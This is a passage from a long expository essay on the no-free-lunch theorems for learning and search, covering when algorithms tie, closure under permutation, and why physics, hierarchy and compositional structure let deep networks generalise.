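Structural risk minimisation can handle some classes of infinite VC dimension. The user divides the class into a sequence of classes of finite dimension, for example by sorting polynomial curves by degree. The method then picks the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty, which is larger for classes with a higher VC dimension and shrinks as the number of examples grows. This gives a weaker guarantee than PAC learning, since the margin of error depends on which class contains the best rule, and the user doesn't know that in advance.

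The guarantee again depends on a choice, because the user decides how to divide up the rules and the theory gives no reason to prefer one division over another. The class of all functions on an infinite set can't be divided into such a sequence, so even with regularisation, no learner can have this guarantee for every possible function.

Sterkenburg argues that a preference for simplicity is a good bet even for someone who doesn't assume that the truth is simple, so justifying it this way isn't circular. He considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. Compared with empirical risk minimisation on the largest class, the margin of error is about half as wide if the best rule is already in the 25th class, and a few per cent wider if it appears only in the 100th. If the chosen rule has a high training error or comes from a late class, the sequence of classes probably suits the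 problem badly, and the user can try another sequence.

This is a reasonable defence of the method, but Sterkenburg acknowledges gaps in it. He has no proof that every method with comparable guarantees must trade fit for simplicity. He makes no claims about some deep learning regularisation techniques that theorists understand less well, and he notes that very flexible models can generalise well without any explicit regularisation.

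### Wolpert's account in 2020

In 2020 Wolpert derived the ties from a more general formula, an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. One list contains the learner's score on each possible target function and depends only on the learner. The other contains the probability of each target function, given the data, and depends only on the world. The learner matches the distribution well if it scores high on the target functions with high probabilities.

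The table of completions above gives the two learners' scores. If all eight completions have a probability of 1/8, both learners get 1.5 of the three unseen inputs right on average. If the completion 1, 1, 1 instead has a probability of 1/2 and the other seven have 1/14 each, the first-digit learner gets about 2.14 right on average, and the majority learner about 0.86.

Wolpert uses the theorems to find hidden assumptions. If someone claims to prove that one learner generalises better than another for every distribution of problems, the proof must contain an assumption about which problems are likely, because the two learners do equally well on average under the uniform distribution. He criticises attempts to derive a preference for simple theories from probability theory alone on these grounds. He also applies the criticism to cross-validation, which means choosing between learners by testing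 them on data held back from training. He says it relies on an assumption that nobody has formalised.

He adds that even if real problems are not uniformly distributed, their distribution could favour either of two learners. If we average over all possible distributions with equal weight, the learners tie again, because the average of those distributions is uniform. This argument was already in Wolpert's 1996 paper, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that it only moves the problem up a level, to the equal weights on distributions. They also question whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to learning problems at all without first explaining what those probabilities would mean.

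## Which collections of problems escape the theorems

All the ties so far come from averages over every possible function, but in practice people search smaller collections of problems. A delivery company searches for short routes, and someone who has forgotten the code of a bicycle lock searches for one code. All search algorithms still tie on some of these smaller collections but not on others. Computer scientists have known the exact condition for a tie since 2001.

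### Closure under permutation

Reshuffling a function means moving its values among the inputs, so that each value occurs as often as before. A set of functions is closed under permutation if reshuffling any function in it always gives a function in the set. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that all search algorithms tie on a set of equally weighted functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. As in Wolpert and Macready's theorem, the algorithms never repeat a query, and a tie means equal results on every measure of success that depends only on the values obtained.

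A lock with four digits has 10,000 possible codes. Its objective function has the value 1 at the right code and 0 everywhere else, so there are 10,000 such functions. Reshuffling the values of any one of them gives a function in the same set, so the set is closed under permutation. If all codes are equally likely, every order of trying them takes 5,000.5 attempts on average. If the manufacturer never uses codes that start with 0, the remaining 9,000 functions are not closed, because a reshuffling can move the 1 to a code such as 0427. Someone who leaves out the unused codes then needs 4,500.5 attempts on average, and someone who tries them first needs 5,500.5.

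Suppose we pick one of the reshufflings of a function at random, each with equal probability. Its values are like shuffled cards, with one face down on each input. An algorithm can use the cards it has already turned over to choose the next one, but every face-down card is equally likely to be any of those left in the pack, so the choice makes no difference. Every closed set consists of one or more such families of reshufflings, so algorithms tie on every closed set.

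For the other half of the theorem, suppose that a set contains a function f but lacks one of its reshufflings, g. One algorithm queries all the inputs in a fixed order. Another uses a different fixed order, chosen so that it would obtain from g the same sequence of values that the first obtains from f. Since g is not in the set, only the first algorithm ever obtains this sequence. The two algorithms therefore differ on a measure that gives one point for this sequence and zero for any other. This proves that some algorithms differ on some measure, but the measure is contrived, and the proof doesn't show that two popular algorithms differ on a measure that people care about.

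### Unequal probabilities

In practice some problems are more common than others. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) extended the condition to any probability distribution over functions. All algorithms tie if and only if functions that are reshufflings of one another have equal probability. Igel and Toussaint credit Matthew Streeter with deriving this independently. If people choose their own lock codes and prefer 1234 to 8068, the condition fails, and a thief who tries popular codes first has an advantage.

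All algorithms can still tie when functions from different families have different probabilities. Suppose each of three inputs independently has the value 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The function with three 1s then has probability 0.729, and the function with three 0s has probability 0.001. But functions with the same number of 1s are equally likely, so all algorithms tie. They all find a 1 more easily than under the uniform distribution, and by the same amount. Wolpert and Macready had already noted in 1997 that independent values of this kind preserve the tie.

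The condition of closure under permutation applies to search, and learners can differ on a distribution where all search algorithms perform equally well. Take the cook who buys one bag of oats for three mornings. The bowls are either all good or all bad, and reshuffling three identical values changes nothing, so this set of two histories is closed under permutation. A search for a good bowl goes equally well whichever morning it starts with. Yet a learner that predicts yesterday's result again makes far fewer mistakes than one that predicts the opposite. The distribution is structured, but a search algorithm can only use information that distinguishes one unqueried point from another, and here the known values carry the same information about every unseen morning.

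### How rare closed sets are

Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, counted the closed sets. A closed set contains either all of a family of reshufflings or none of it, and a family is determined by how many inputs have each value. The number of families is

K = (|X| + |Y| − 1)! / (|X|! × (|Y| − 1)!)

where the exclamation mark stands for the product of all whole numbers up to the one before it. There are therefore 2^K − 1 non-empty closed sets, out of 2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1 non-empty sets of functions.

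With three inputs and the values 0 and 1, the functions fall into four families, according to whether they have zero, one, two or three 1s. Of the 255 nonempty sets of these functions, 15 are closed. With eight inputs, there are nine families and 511 closed sets out of about 10⁷⁷, or about 4 in 10⁷⁵. When the functions have unequal weights, the condition is even rarer. Igel and Toussaint point out that a distribution chosen at random satisfies it with probability zero.

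The count gives every set of functions the same weight, so it doesn't show how often the theorem applies to real problems, which aren't drawn at random from all possible sets. Critics reject the same kind of assumption about functions in the theorem itself. The lock with equally likely codes is an ordinary problem, and its set is closed. Closed sets are also numerous in absolute terms, with more than 2 to the power of four trillion of them for 100 inputs and ten values. Igel and Toussaint themselves raised the possibility that the closed sets are the ones that matter in practice, and they gave a separate argument against it.

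Breaking the condition can also have a negligible effect. If we remove a single function from the 10¹⁰⁰ functions on 100 points, the remaining set is not closed, but on any score between 0 and 1, the averages of two algorithms differ by at most about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The difference is also tiny for most sets in the count. A set chosen at random contains about half of all functions, and the averages of two algorithms picked in advance will typically differ by no more than about 10⁻⁵⁰. Igel and Toussaint say that their result doesn't measure the differences between algorithms and ensures only the possibility of a "free appetizer".

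### Neighbours with similar values

Their separate argument is about neighbouring inputs. Suppose that some pairs of inputs are neighbours, and that no function in a set changes by more than a certain limit between neighbours. Suppose also that the highest and lowest values of at least one function in the set differ by more than this limit. Some reshuffling of that function puts its highest value next to its lowest, which breaks the limit, so the reshuffled function is not in the set and the set is not closed under permutation. This covers the smooth functions on 100 points from the hill-climbing example, which never change by more than 1 from one point to the next. A set that respects such a limit can be closed only if none of its functions varies by more than the limit across all inputs.

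Travelling salesman problems have a limit of this kind. Suppose there are ten cities, and any two are between 10 and 20 km apart by road. If two trips differ in only two legs, their lengths differ by at most 20 km. On some such maps, the shortest trip is 100 km and the longest is 200 km. A reshuffling could assign these two lengths to trips that differ in only two legs, but no map with these distances would produce the resulting function.

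A limit on the number of local minima, which are points lower than all their neighbours, works in the same way. A set that leaves out functions with as many local minima as their values allow is missing some reshufflings. Igel and Toussaint give parity as an example of an excluded function. Parity is 1 if a string of binary digits contains an even number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Changing any one digit changes the value, so every string with value 0 is a local minimum, and these make up half of all strings.

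A limit on program length can also break the tie. There are about a billion strings of 30 binary digits. If a function gives each string a different value, specifying one of its reshufflings takes 3.8 gigabytes on average. One-gigabyte programs can compute some functions of this type, such as the one that reads the string as a number, but not all of the reshufflings. Streeter proved in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold* (2003) that a sufficiently strict limit on description length breaks the tie. Droste, Jansen and Wegener similarly argued in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics* (2002) that ties cannot occur in realistic scenarios based on complexity. Short descriptions alone don't guarantee this, because each lock function is fully described by its short code, yet all algorithms tie on the full set of lock functions.

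None of this identifies a better algorithm, but Christensen and Oppacher did so in 2001 with a simple method for finding low values. Whitley (2004) describes it in *New Insights about No Free Lunch*. The algorithm queries a sample of points to estimate the median value. When a point's value is below the median, the algorithm queries a neighbour next. Otherwise, it picks a new point at random. On a line of points that all have different values, this beats random search if the peaks and valleys span at least six points on average.

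Whitley also tested local search, which keeps moving to better neighbours, with restarts from random points. He used three standard test functions, each at two levels of numerical precision, and counted a point as good if it was in the best 10%. Between 50% and 80% of the points that local search sampled were good, and between 58% and 90% for a version adapted to stay near good points, compared with about 10% for blind picking. These gains are large, but the functions were designed for testing search algorithms. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) studied functions that assign one of two values to each possible order of a list. It reports that some groups of algorithms were more efficient than others on restricted sets of these functions. The study used lists of four items, which have 24 possible orders and about 16.8 million such functions.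 Lists of ten items would have 2^3,628,800 functions, far too many to check.

### Four points in a line

An example with only 24 functions shows how two algorithms tie and how the tie breaks. Four points, numbered 1 to 4, lie in a line, and each has a different value from 0 to 3. Each algorithm has three queries to find the point with value 3. The first, the climber, queries points 2 and 3, then the end point next to the higher of the two. The second, the descender, also starts with points 2 and 3 but then queries the end point next to the lower one.

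Both algorithms succeed whenever the 3 is at point 2 or point 3, which happens in 12 of the 24 arrangements. In the other 12, exactly one of them succeeds. The table lists these arrangements by their values at points 1 to 4.

| Position of the 3 | Only the climber finds it | Only the descender finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 3210, 3201, 3102 | 3120, 3021, 3012 |
| Point 4 | 0123, 1023, 2013 | 0213, 1203, 2103 |

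Each algorithm therefore succeeds on 18 of the 24 arrangements. These arrangements are all the reshufflings of one function, so the theorem implies that any algorithm that makes three different queries succeeds on 18.

In eight of the arrangements the values rise to a single peak and then fall, or only rise, or only fall. These are 3210, 0321, 1320, 2310, 0132, 0231, 1230 and 0123. The climber finds the 3 in all eight, while the descender finds it in six, missing 3210 and 0123. The set of eight is not closed under permutation, since swapping the middle two values of 3210 gives 3120, which has two peaks.

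The climber loses this advantage on the 16 arrangements with more than one peak, where it succeeds ten times and the descender 12 times. Whitley concludes that if one search algorithm beats another on a set of test problems, it must lose to the other on the remaining reshufflings of those problems. These losses therefore occur on functions that have the same values in different places, and a user may never encounter any of them.

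### Performance as an inner product

The inner product that Wolpert uses for learners, which combines a list of results with a list of probabilities, also gives the average performance of a search algorithm:

average performance of a = Σ_f P(f) × r(a, f)

Here P(f) is the probability of the function f, and r(a, f) is the result of running algorithm a on f. In the four-point example, r is 1 if the algorithm finds the 3 and 0 if it doesn't.

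If all 24 arrangements are equally likely, each algorithm succeeds with probability 18/24, or 0.75. Now suppose the eight single-peaked arrangements have a total probability of q, shared equally among them, and the other 16 share the rest equally. The descender still succeeds with probability 0.75 for any q, because it finds the 3 in three quarters of each group. The climber succeeds with probability 0.625 + 0.375q. It is better than the descender if q is more than one third, the share of single-peaked arrangements under equal weights, and worse if q is less.

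Wolpert and Macready interpret the formula geometrically. Each list is an arrow in a space with one dimension per function, here 24. The uniform distribution's arrow points along the diagonal, equally far in every dimension. Since every algorithm's list contains 18 ones and six zeros, all the algorithms' arrows have the same length and make the same 30-degree angle with the diagonal, so they lie on a cone around it. If the distribution's arrow points away from the diagonal, it can be closer in angle to some algorithms' arrows than to others. The best match is the algorithm whose arrow has the largest inner product with the distribution's arrow.

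The formula is hard to use directly. Wolpert and Macready admit that it is often difficult to write down a plausible distribution, and then to work out which algorithm suits it best. They suggest that years of research on the travelling salesman problem have produced algorithms that match the problems researchers are interested in, without anyone stating the distribution. This works only if the test problems resemble the real ones. Whitley gives the example of scheduling jobs in a factory, where researchers usually generate test problems at random. In a real factory, a job that takes a long time on one machine may take a long time on all of them, so an algorithm that suits the random problems may not suit the real ones.

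McDermott (2019) finds little disagreement about the mathematics, even among people who say the theorems are unimportant in practice. The theorems imply that success depends on matching the algorithm to the problem.

### Does the structure have to be known?

Wolpert and Macready argue that a user must know what structure the problems have and choose an algorithm that reflects it for the choice to be justified. Even if real problems have structure and the theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, that alone is no reason to use hill climbing, because structure can favour any algorithm.

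The four-point example supports them. Swapping the values at points 1 and 4 turns every arrangement that only the climber solves into one that only the descender solves. For example, 3210 becomes 0213. Doing this to all eight single-peaked arrangements gives a distribution that is just as far from uniform, but now the descender always succeeds and the climber succeeds only six times in eight. Someone who knows only that the distribution is not uniform can't tell whether the climber or the descender will do better.

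Whitley makes a similar point about random number generators. A generator is a short program, so its output is highly structured in one sense, but programmers design it to have as little usable pattern as possible. An objective function produced by a short program therefore won't necessarily have high values next to other high values, which is the pattern a hill climber relies on.

Wolpert and Macready support their objection with the result that all algorithms tie when their performance is averaged over all possible distributions, in search as well as in learning. Wolpert proves this by symmetry. No function has a special position among the distributions, so each must have the same average probability, which is 1/24 in the four-point example. By the inner-product formula, an algorithm's performance averaged over all distributions equals its performance under this average distribution. The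 average distribution is uniform, so all algorithms tie, although almost none of the distributions being averaged is uniform.

This is a good argument against justifying an algorithm without assumptions, but a matched algorithm can work without anyone knowing that it matches. If the single-peaked arrangements are the only ones that occur, the climber finds the 3 every time, even if its user picked it by tossing a coin. The average over all distributions includes many under which the climber would do worse, but those don't affect its results on this one. Wolpert and Macready accept this, writing that without knowledge of the problem, success relies on a "fortuitous" match.

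A user may also need to know only a little about the problem. The difference between the climber's success rate and the descender's is the total probability of the six arrangements that only the climber solves, minus the total probability of the six that only the descender solves. To prefer the climber, a user has to know only which total is larger, not the probability of any single arrangement. For example, someone looking for the highest point on a road knows enough if they know that the road goes over a single hill.

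Experience is the obvious source of that knowledge. Wolpert considers two professors, Smith and Jones, who each choose a search algorithm for every new problem. Smith's choices have done better in most cases so far. By the theorem for learning, predicting that Smith will keep winning does no better, under the uniform average, than predicting that Jones will start to win. This holds even if Jones always picks random search. A track record therefore supports an algorithm only if past problems carry information about future ones. This is Hume's problem of induction again, and the average over distributions doesn't make it worse. The average also leaves open whether the problems people actually face have enough in common, for instance because they come from the same physical world.

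### Almost no free lunch

Droste and colleagues showed in a 2002 paper that for any function a search algorithm can optimise efficiently, there are many closely related functions on which the same algorithm does badly. They call this result an "almost no free lunch" theorem.

The lecture slides *CS4618 Artificial Intelligence I* (Jansen, 2012) give the exact statement. Let f be a function from strings of n bits to whole numbers from 0 to N − 1, and take any black-box algorithm, randomised or not. Then there are at least N^(2^(n/3) − 1) functions, with values from 0 to N, for which the algorithm has a probability of at least 1 − 2^(−n/3) of failing to find the optimum within 2^(n/3) queries.

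We can build such functions by hiding a new optimum where the algorithm is unlikely to look. Suppose that n is 30 and N is 10. We divide the roughly one billion strings into about a million blocks of 1,024 strings each. When the algorithm searches f, its first 1,024 queries can reach at most 1,024 of these blocks, so there is a block that they reach with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. We choose one string in that block and give it the value 10, which is higher than anything in f. The other 1,023 strings in the block can have any of the old values, which gives 10^1,023 functions. Until the algorithm enters the block, it obtains the same values as it would from f, so its first 1,024 queries miss the new optimum with a probability of at least 1,023 in 1,024.

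Some of these functions are hardly more complicated than f, because a programmer can make them by adding a single line to f that returns 10 for the chosen string. So limiting a set to functions with short programs doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will work on all of them.

The theorem doesn't establish how often such functions occur in practice. Like the textbook theorem for learners, it constructs bad cases for each algorithm separately, and a different algorithm could query the chosen string first. Missing the new optimum may also matter little, because the algorithm still finds values as good as those it would find on f, except in the rare runs when it enters the altered block. A delivery company loses very little by missing a hidden route one kilometre shorter than its best one, but someone trying to open a lock fails unless they find the hidden string.

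## The structure that physics gives to real data

A programmer can put a function's optimum anywhere, but most neural network data come from cameras, microphones and people, which all obey physical laws. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, use this to explain how fairly small networks can succeed.

Lin and colleagues begin by asking how neural networks can be as small as they are. There are 2^(2^n) ways to label every string of n binary digits with a 0 or a 1, so a network needs at least 2^n bits to describe a typical one. If n is more than 260, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe. Yet networks with a few million weights can sort images with a million pixels into cats and dogs. Lin and colleagues answer that small networks can represent only a tiny fraction of all functions, but the functions people care about are also a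 tiny fraction, and physics makes the two sets similar. They support this claim with four properties of physical systems.

### Energy functions on a grid of pixels

In physics, an energy function assigns an energy to every state of a system, and at a fixed temperature, states with lower energy are more probable. Lin and colleagues extend this idea to any data by defining the energy of an input x as −ln p(x | y), where p(x | y) is the probability of x in the category y. For example, y might be "cat" and x a particular photograph. Someone who knows the photograph's energy for each category, and how common each category is, can calculate the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The last layer of a standard classifier does this calculation, so the rest of the network only has to compute the energies.

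An energy function can still be extremely complicated. A grid of 10 by 10 pixels, each with the value 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. We can write any energy function on this grid as a sum of terms, each a coefficient times the product of the pixel values in some group. In general, the sum needs one coefficient for every possible group, which makes 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients.

The first property that reduces this number is low polynomial order, where each term multiplies only a few variables. Energy functions in physics typically have an order between 2 and 4, partly because a few low-order terms approximate any smooth function well near a resting point, and partly because higher-order terms tend to become negligible when we observe a system only at large scales. If the order is 2, the grid needs 100 coefficients for single pixels and 4,950 for pairs.

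A network can exploit low order because it can multiply two numbers, u and v, with only four units. Suppose each unit applies the same smooth, curved function σ to its input. For small inputs, σ(w) + σ(−w) is roughly a constant plus a multiple of w². Subtracting this sum at w = u − v from the sum at w = u + v cancels the constants and leaves roughly a multiple of (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. Four units can make the error as small as we like, but eliminating it would require infinitely large weights.

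Locality is the principle that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings. If each pixel in a 10-by-10 image interacts only with the pixels beside, above and below it, only 180 of the 4,950 pairs of pixels interact. A network can exploit locality by connecting each unit in its first layer to a small patch of the image instead of the whole.

The remaining reduction in coefficients on the grid comes from symmetry. If the same rule applies everywhere and we ignore the edges, one coefficient covers all single pixels, another all horizontal pairs, and a third all vertical pairs. Convolutional networks use this symmetry by applying the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

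| What we assume about the grid | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Only single pixels and pairs matter | 5,050 |
| Only neighbouring pairs matter | 280 |
| The same rule applies everywhere | 3 |

Real data don't always keep these properties. Lin and colleagues warn that if we discard some of the variables of a simple system, or observe only mixtures of them, the energy function of what remains is usually complicated. Rearranging the pixels of every photograph in a collection in the same random way would also cause problems. No information would be lost, but a unit that examines a small patch would receive unrelated pixels. The last row of the table is also much too simple for photographs. Three numbers can describe a basic model of a magnet, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way, but no values of those numbers would make the model produce pictures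 of cats.

### Data made in steps

The fourth property is that physical processes often produce data in a sequence of simple steps. In a simplified example from Lin and colleagues, a single bit determines whether an image shows a cat or a dog. The animal's shape, colouring and posture depend on that bit. The rules of optics then turn the animal into a flat picture, and further steps change its size and position and add a background. Each step depends only on the result of the one before. Describing a few simple steps takes far fewer numbers than listing a probability for every image.

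Lin and colleagues prove that when an image is produced in a series of steps, a classifier can work backwards through them one at a time without losing any information about the category that is still in the image. The function from image to category is then a chain of simpler functions, and a deep network can use a few layers for each. Astronomers already do something similar with data from the Planck satellite. About ten numbers describe the universe as a whole, and a chain of physical processes leads from them to the roughly 10¹² numbers the satellite recorded. Researchers have worked out efficient ways to reverse each step by hand.

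A network that does everything in one layer can need far more units than a deep one. A deep network can multiply 32 numbers with about 160 units by multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output, needs 2³² units, or about 4.3 billion.

These results describe which functions a network of a given size can represent. Lin and colleagues explicitly leave aside how quickly a network can learn them. The no free lunch theorems for learning concern what a learner can infer from limited examples, so answering them also requires showing that structure reduces the number of examples needed.

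### The curse of dimensionality

Smoothness is the most familiar kind of structure, but it helps little when inputs have many features. Suppose each input is a point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the target function has a limited slope. If P examples are spread evenly through the cube, neighbouring examples are about P^(−1/d) apart. A learner that copies the value of the nearest example has an error of at most roughly this size. To halve the error, it needs 2^d times as many examples, an exponential growth known as the curse of dimensionality. That is four times as many in two dimensions, but about 10³⁰ times as many in 100 dimensions.

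To guarantee a given accuracy on all functions with a limited slope, any learner needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the input dimension d. The reason is much the same as in the textbook no free lunch theorem. The function could have a small bump in any gap between examples, and the examples carry no information about whether it does. Smoother functions leave less room for bumps. If the function has s bounded derivatives and the values have no noise, the best guaranteed error with P examples shrinks as P^(−s/d), so halving it takes 2^(d/s) times the data. With noisy values, the mean squared error shrinks at best as P^(−2s/(2s + d)).

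One way to reduce d uses the fact that real inputs occupy only a small part of the space. Photographs of a cup can differ in viewing angle, distance and lighting, but most arrangements of pixels don't look like a photograph of anything. If the inputs lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, the surface's dimension replaces d in the formula. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate of about 50 for this dimension in ImageNet, a collection of roughly ten million labelled photographs.

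Fifty dimensions are still far too many to cover with data. Ten million photographs, treated as points spread evenly through a 50-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, would be about 0.7 apart. Reducing the distance to 0.1 would take 10⁵⁰ photographs. Smoothness could compensate for such sparse data only if the target function had dozens of bounded derivatives, which Cagnetta and colleagues consider unrealistic. They add that simpler learning methods can also exploit smoothness and low dimension, so these properties can't explain why deep networks do much better than those methods on many benchmarks.

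### Functions built from small parts

A function of many variables is much easier to approximate if it is built from functions of only a few. For example, a function of eight variables might combine them in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, then combine the last two. It then consists of seven functions with two inputs each. Researchers call such functions compositionally sparse.

Tomaso Poggio, who studies learning in brains and machines, and his colleagues proved a theorem about how much a network can gain from this structure. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for making compositional sparsity central to the theory of deep learning, summarises the result. To approximate such a function of d variables within an error of ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) weights. A deep network whose connections follow the structure of the function needs only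 about d × ε^(−2), because each part has two inputs. With eight variables and an error of 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, that is 100 million weights for the network with one hidden layer and 800 for the deep one.

Fewer weights also make generalisation easier. In *Why and When Can Deep—but Not Shallow—Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016), Poggio and his colleagues point out that there are fewer compositional functions than functions in general. Picking a rule from a smaller set of candidates takes fewer examples, as in the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation.

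Compositional sparsity is very common. *Position* includes a corollary that a deep network of moderate size can approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently. This is plausible because a computer calculates everything in steps involving only a few bits each. But the corollary shows only that suitable weights exist, not how to find them from examples. The theorem also assumes that the network's connections already follow the function's structure, which a user may not know.

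### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can discover such a structure. They invented a classification task, the random hierarchy model, in which fixed rules expand each class label into a string of features. One version has eight classes and three levels of rules. Each class can turn into any of eight pairs of high-level features. Each of those features can turn into any of eight pairs of lower-level features, and a third round produces a string of eight features. They choose the rules at random, but no pair can come from two different features.

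In this version, the hierarchy of rules is the only useful structure. Every one of the 8⁸ possible strings, about 16.8 million, belongs to exactly one class, so the inputs don't lie on a lower-dimensional surface. The task isn't smooth either, because changing a single feature can change the class.

Cagnetta and colleagues counted a task as learned when a network's error on new strings fell below a tenth of the error from random guessing. Deep networks needed about n × m^L examples, where n is the number of classes, m the number of alternative expansions of each feature and L the number of levels. In the version above, that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, or about one in 4,000 of the possible strings. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a substantial fraction of all possible strings. With a fourth level, the strings have 16 features, and by the same formula deep networks would need about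 32,768 of the 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible strings.

The networks seem to succeed by finding synonyms, which are different pairs that come from the same higher-level feature. Within any class, two synonyms are equally likely to appear at a given place in the string. With few examples, chance variation hides this pattern. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated that it becomes detectable at about n × m^L examples, the number the networks needed. They also found that the networks' deeper layers stopped reacting to swapped synonyms at that number of examples. Once a network treats synonyms alike, it can replace each pair with one feature, which halves the length of the string, and then repeat the process.

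The hierarchy alone isn't enough for deep networks to learn the task. When Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that removed all correlation between individual pairs and classes, deep networks did little better than guessing, even with more than 90% of all possible strings in the training data. The simplest case of this altered task is parity, which Igel and Toussaint used as an example of a function with many local minima. In parity, a group of digits that leaves out even one carries no information about the answer, so a learner can't make partial progress, even though a short chain of two-digit operations computes the function.

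The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many training examples a network needs for real images. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms. They get between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which they find comparable to what modern networks need. The test is weak because they chose values that seemed reasonable and the resulting range is wide.

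The theoretical support has become stronger since 2023. The original formula relied on experiments and an approximate argument, but *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn the task with about m^L examples. The model is still unrealistic in other ways. All its rules are equally likely, so no example is more typical than another. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) points this out and studies a version in which some rules are much more common.

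### Tests on language and images

The idea that a network learns a pattern once the pattern stands out from chance variation has also passed a test on text. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted how quickly language models improve with more data. These models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it.

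The prediction depends on two properties of the text. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens roughly as n^(−β). The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its minimum with a gap that shrinks as n^(−γ). In a training set of P tokens, chance variation in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its avoidable error should shrink as P^(−γ/(2β)).

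For TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by language models, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much text should let a model use context almost four times as far back and cut its avoidable error by about 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141, so the same increase in text should cut avoidable error by about 28%. Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style networks on different amounts of text, and the improvement was consistent with both predictions.

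This is much better evidence than the CIFAR-10 estimate, because nobody adjusted the exponents to fit the improvement. It isn't fully independent of neural networks, since the value of γ came from the errors of trained models, though several different kinds of model gave similar values. The experiments also covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and can use more than 100,000 at once. The formula takes the statistics of language as given, and *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025), which derives similar laws from the growth of vocabulary, doesn't explain why language has such statistics either.

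Researchers have looked for signs of a hierarchy in images using diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. They add noise to a photograph, let the model remove it, and compare the result with the original. If images are structured hierarchically, a little noise should change only details, while at some higher noise level the class should suddenly change, along with large parts of the image. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) reports such a transition in results averaged across 100,000 ImageNet samples. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) used 344 photographs with 128 runs each, and found that changes in distant parts of the image were most strongly linked at the noise level where the class changed.

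These results fit the theory, but they are indirect. One neural network produced the new images, and another, CLIP, measured how their content had changed, so some of the pattern could come from the networks. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) also states that the proposed hierarchy concerns the meaning of an image, such as a face and its parts, not the arrangement of its pixels.

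### Cats, fraud and encryption

Physical laws limit how matter can behave, but "cat" and "fraud" are human categories. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a polynomial in a variable whose value is "cat" makes no sense. So they start from the probability of an image given the category, which depends on how animals grow and how light travels, and use it to calculate the probability of the category given the image.

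In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, the philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward (2025) agree that facts about the world explain why networks generalise, but they doubt that the simple functions of physics have much to do with recognising dogs. They look instead at the statistics of images. Nearby pixels usually have similar brightness, except at the edges of objects, and photographs have similar statistics at different resolutions. They think networks must use correlations among three or more pixels to tell classes apart. They support this with plots of handwritten digits, in which the patterns for groups of three pixels differ more between digits than the patterns for pairs do. The plots show that three-pixel correlations contain information that could help distinguish the digits, but they cover one simple dataset and don't show that networks use this information.

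Their account better answers the worry about human categories, because people also recognise objects from regularities in what they see. A network that learns human labels is therefore learning to use regularities that human brains already use. Most photographs of cats and dogs are also easy to tell apart, so a learner can slightly misplace the boundary between the categories without misclassifying many images. Lin and colleagues give a similar answer for drawings, text and music, which they expect to be much more like the natural data that inspired them than like random data.

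Neither reply works as well for fraud detection. A bank's records are a table, and the order of its columns is arbitrary, so locality and symmetry have no obvious counterpart. Batterman and Woodward cite comparisons from 2022 in which neural networks did worse on tables than methods based on decision trees, and they attribute this to the missing structure. Fraudsters also try to make their transactions look like everyone else's, which removes the correlations that a learner needs.

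Encryption is an extreme case. A phone can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second, so encryption takes little computation. By the corollary in *Position*, a deep network of moderate size could represent it, including the secret key. But if the cipher is secure, no learner with a realistic amount of computing time can distinguish its output from random digits without the key. Every such learner therefore predicts a digit of the encrypted message about as well as blind guessing would, which is the result Wolpert's theorem gives for the uniform average.

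Lin and colleagues mention cryptography only briefly, as an attempt to produce random-looking patterns that defeat any search for regularities. Their argument still holds if such functions are rare among the problems people want to solve, which seems likely because designing a secure cipher takes expert work. But ciphers also obey the laws of physics, so those laws can't guarantee that a problem is learnable. The experiments with the random hierarchy model suggest a more useful condition, that small parts of the input must carry some information about the answer on their own.

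## Simplicity as a general assumption about problems

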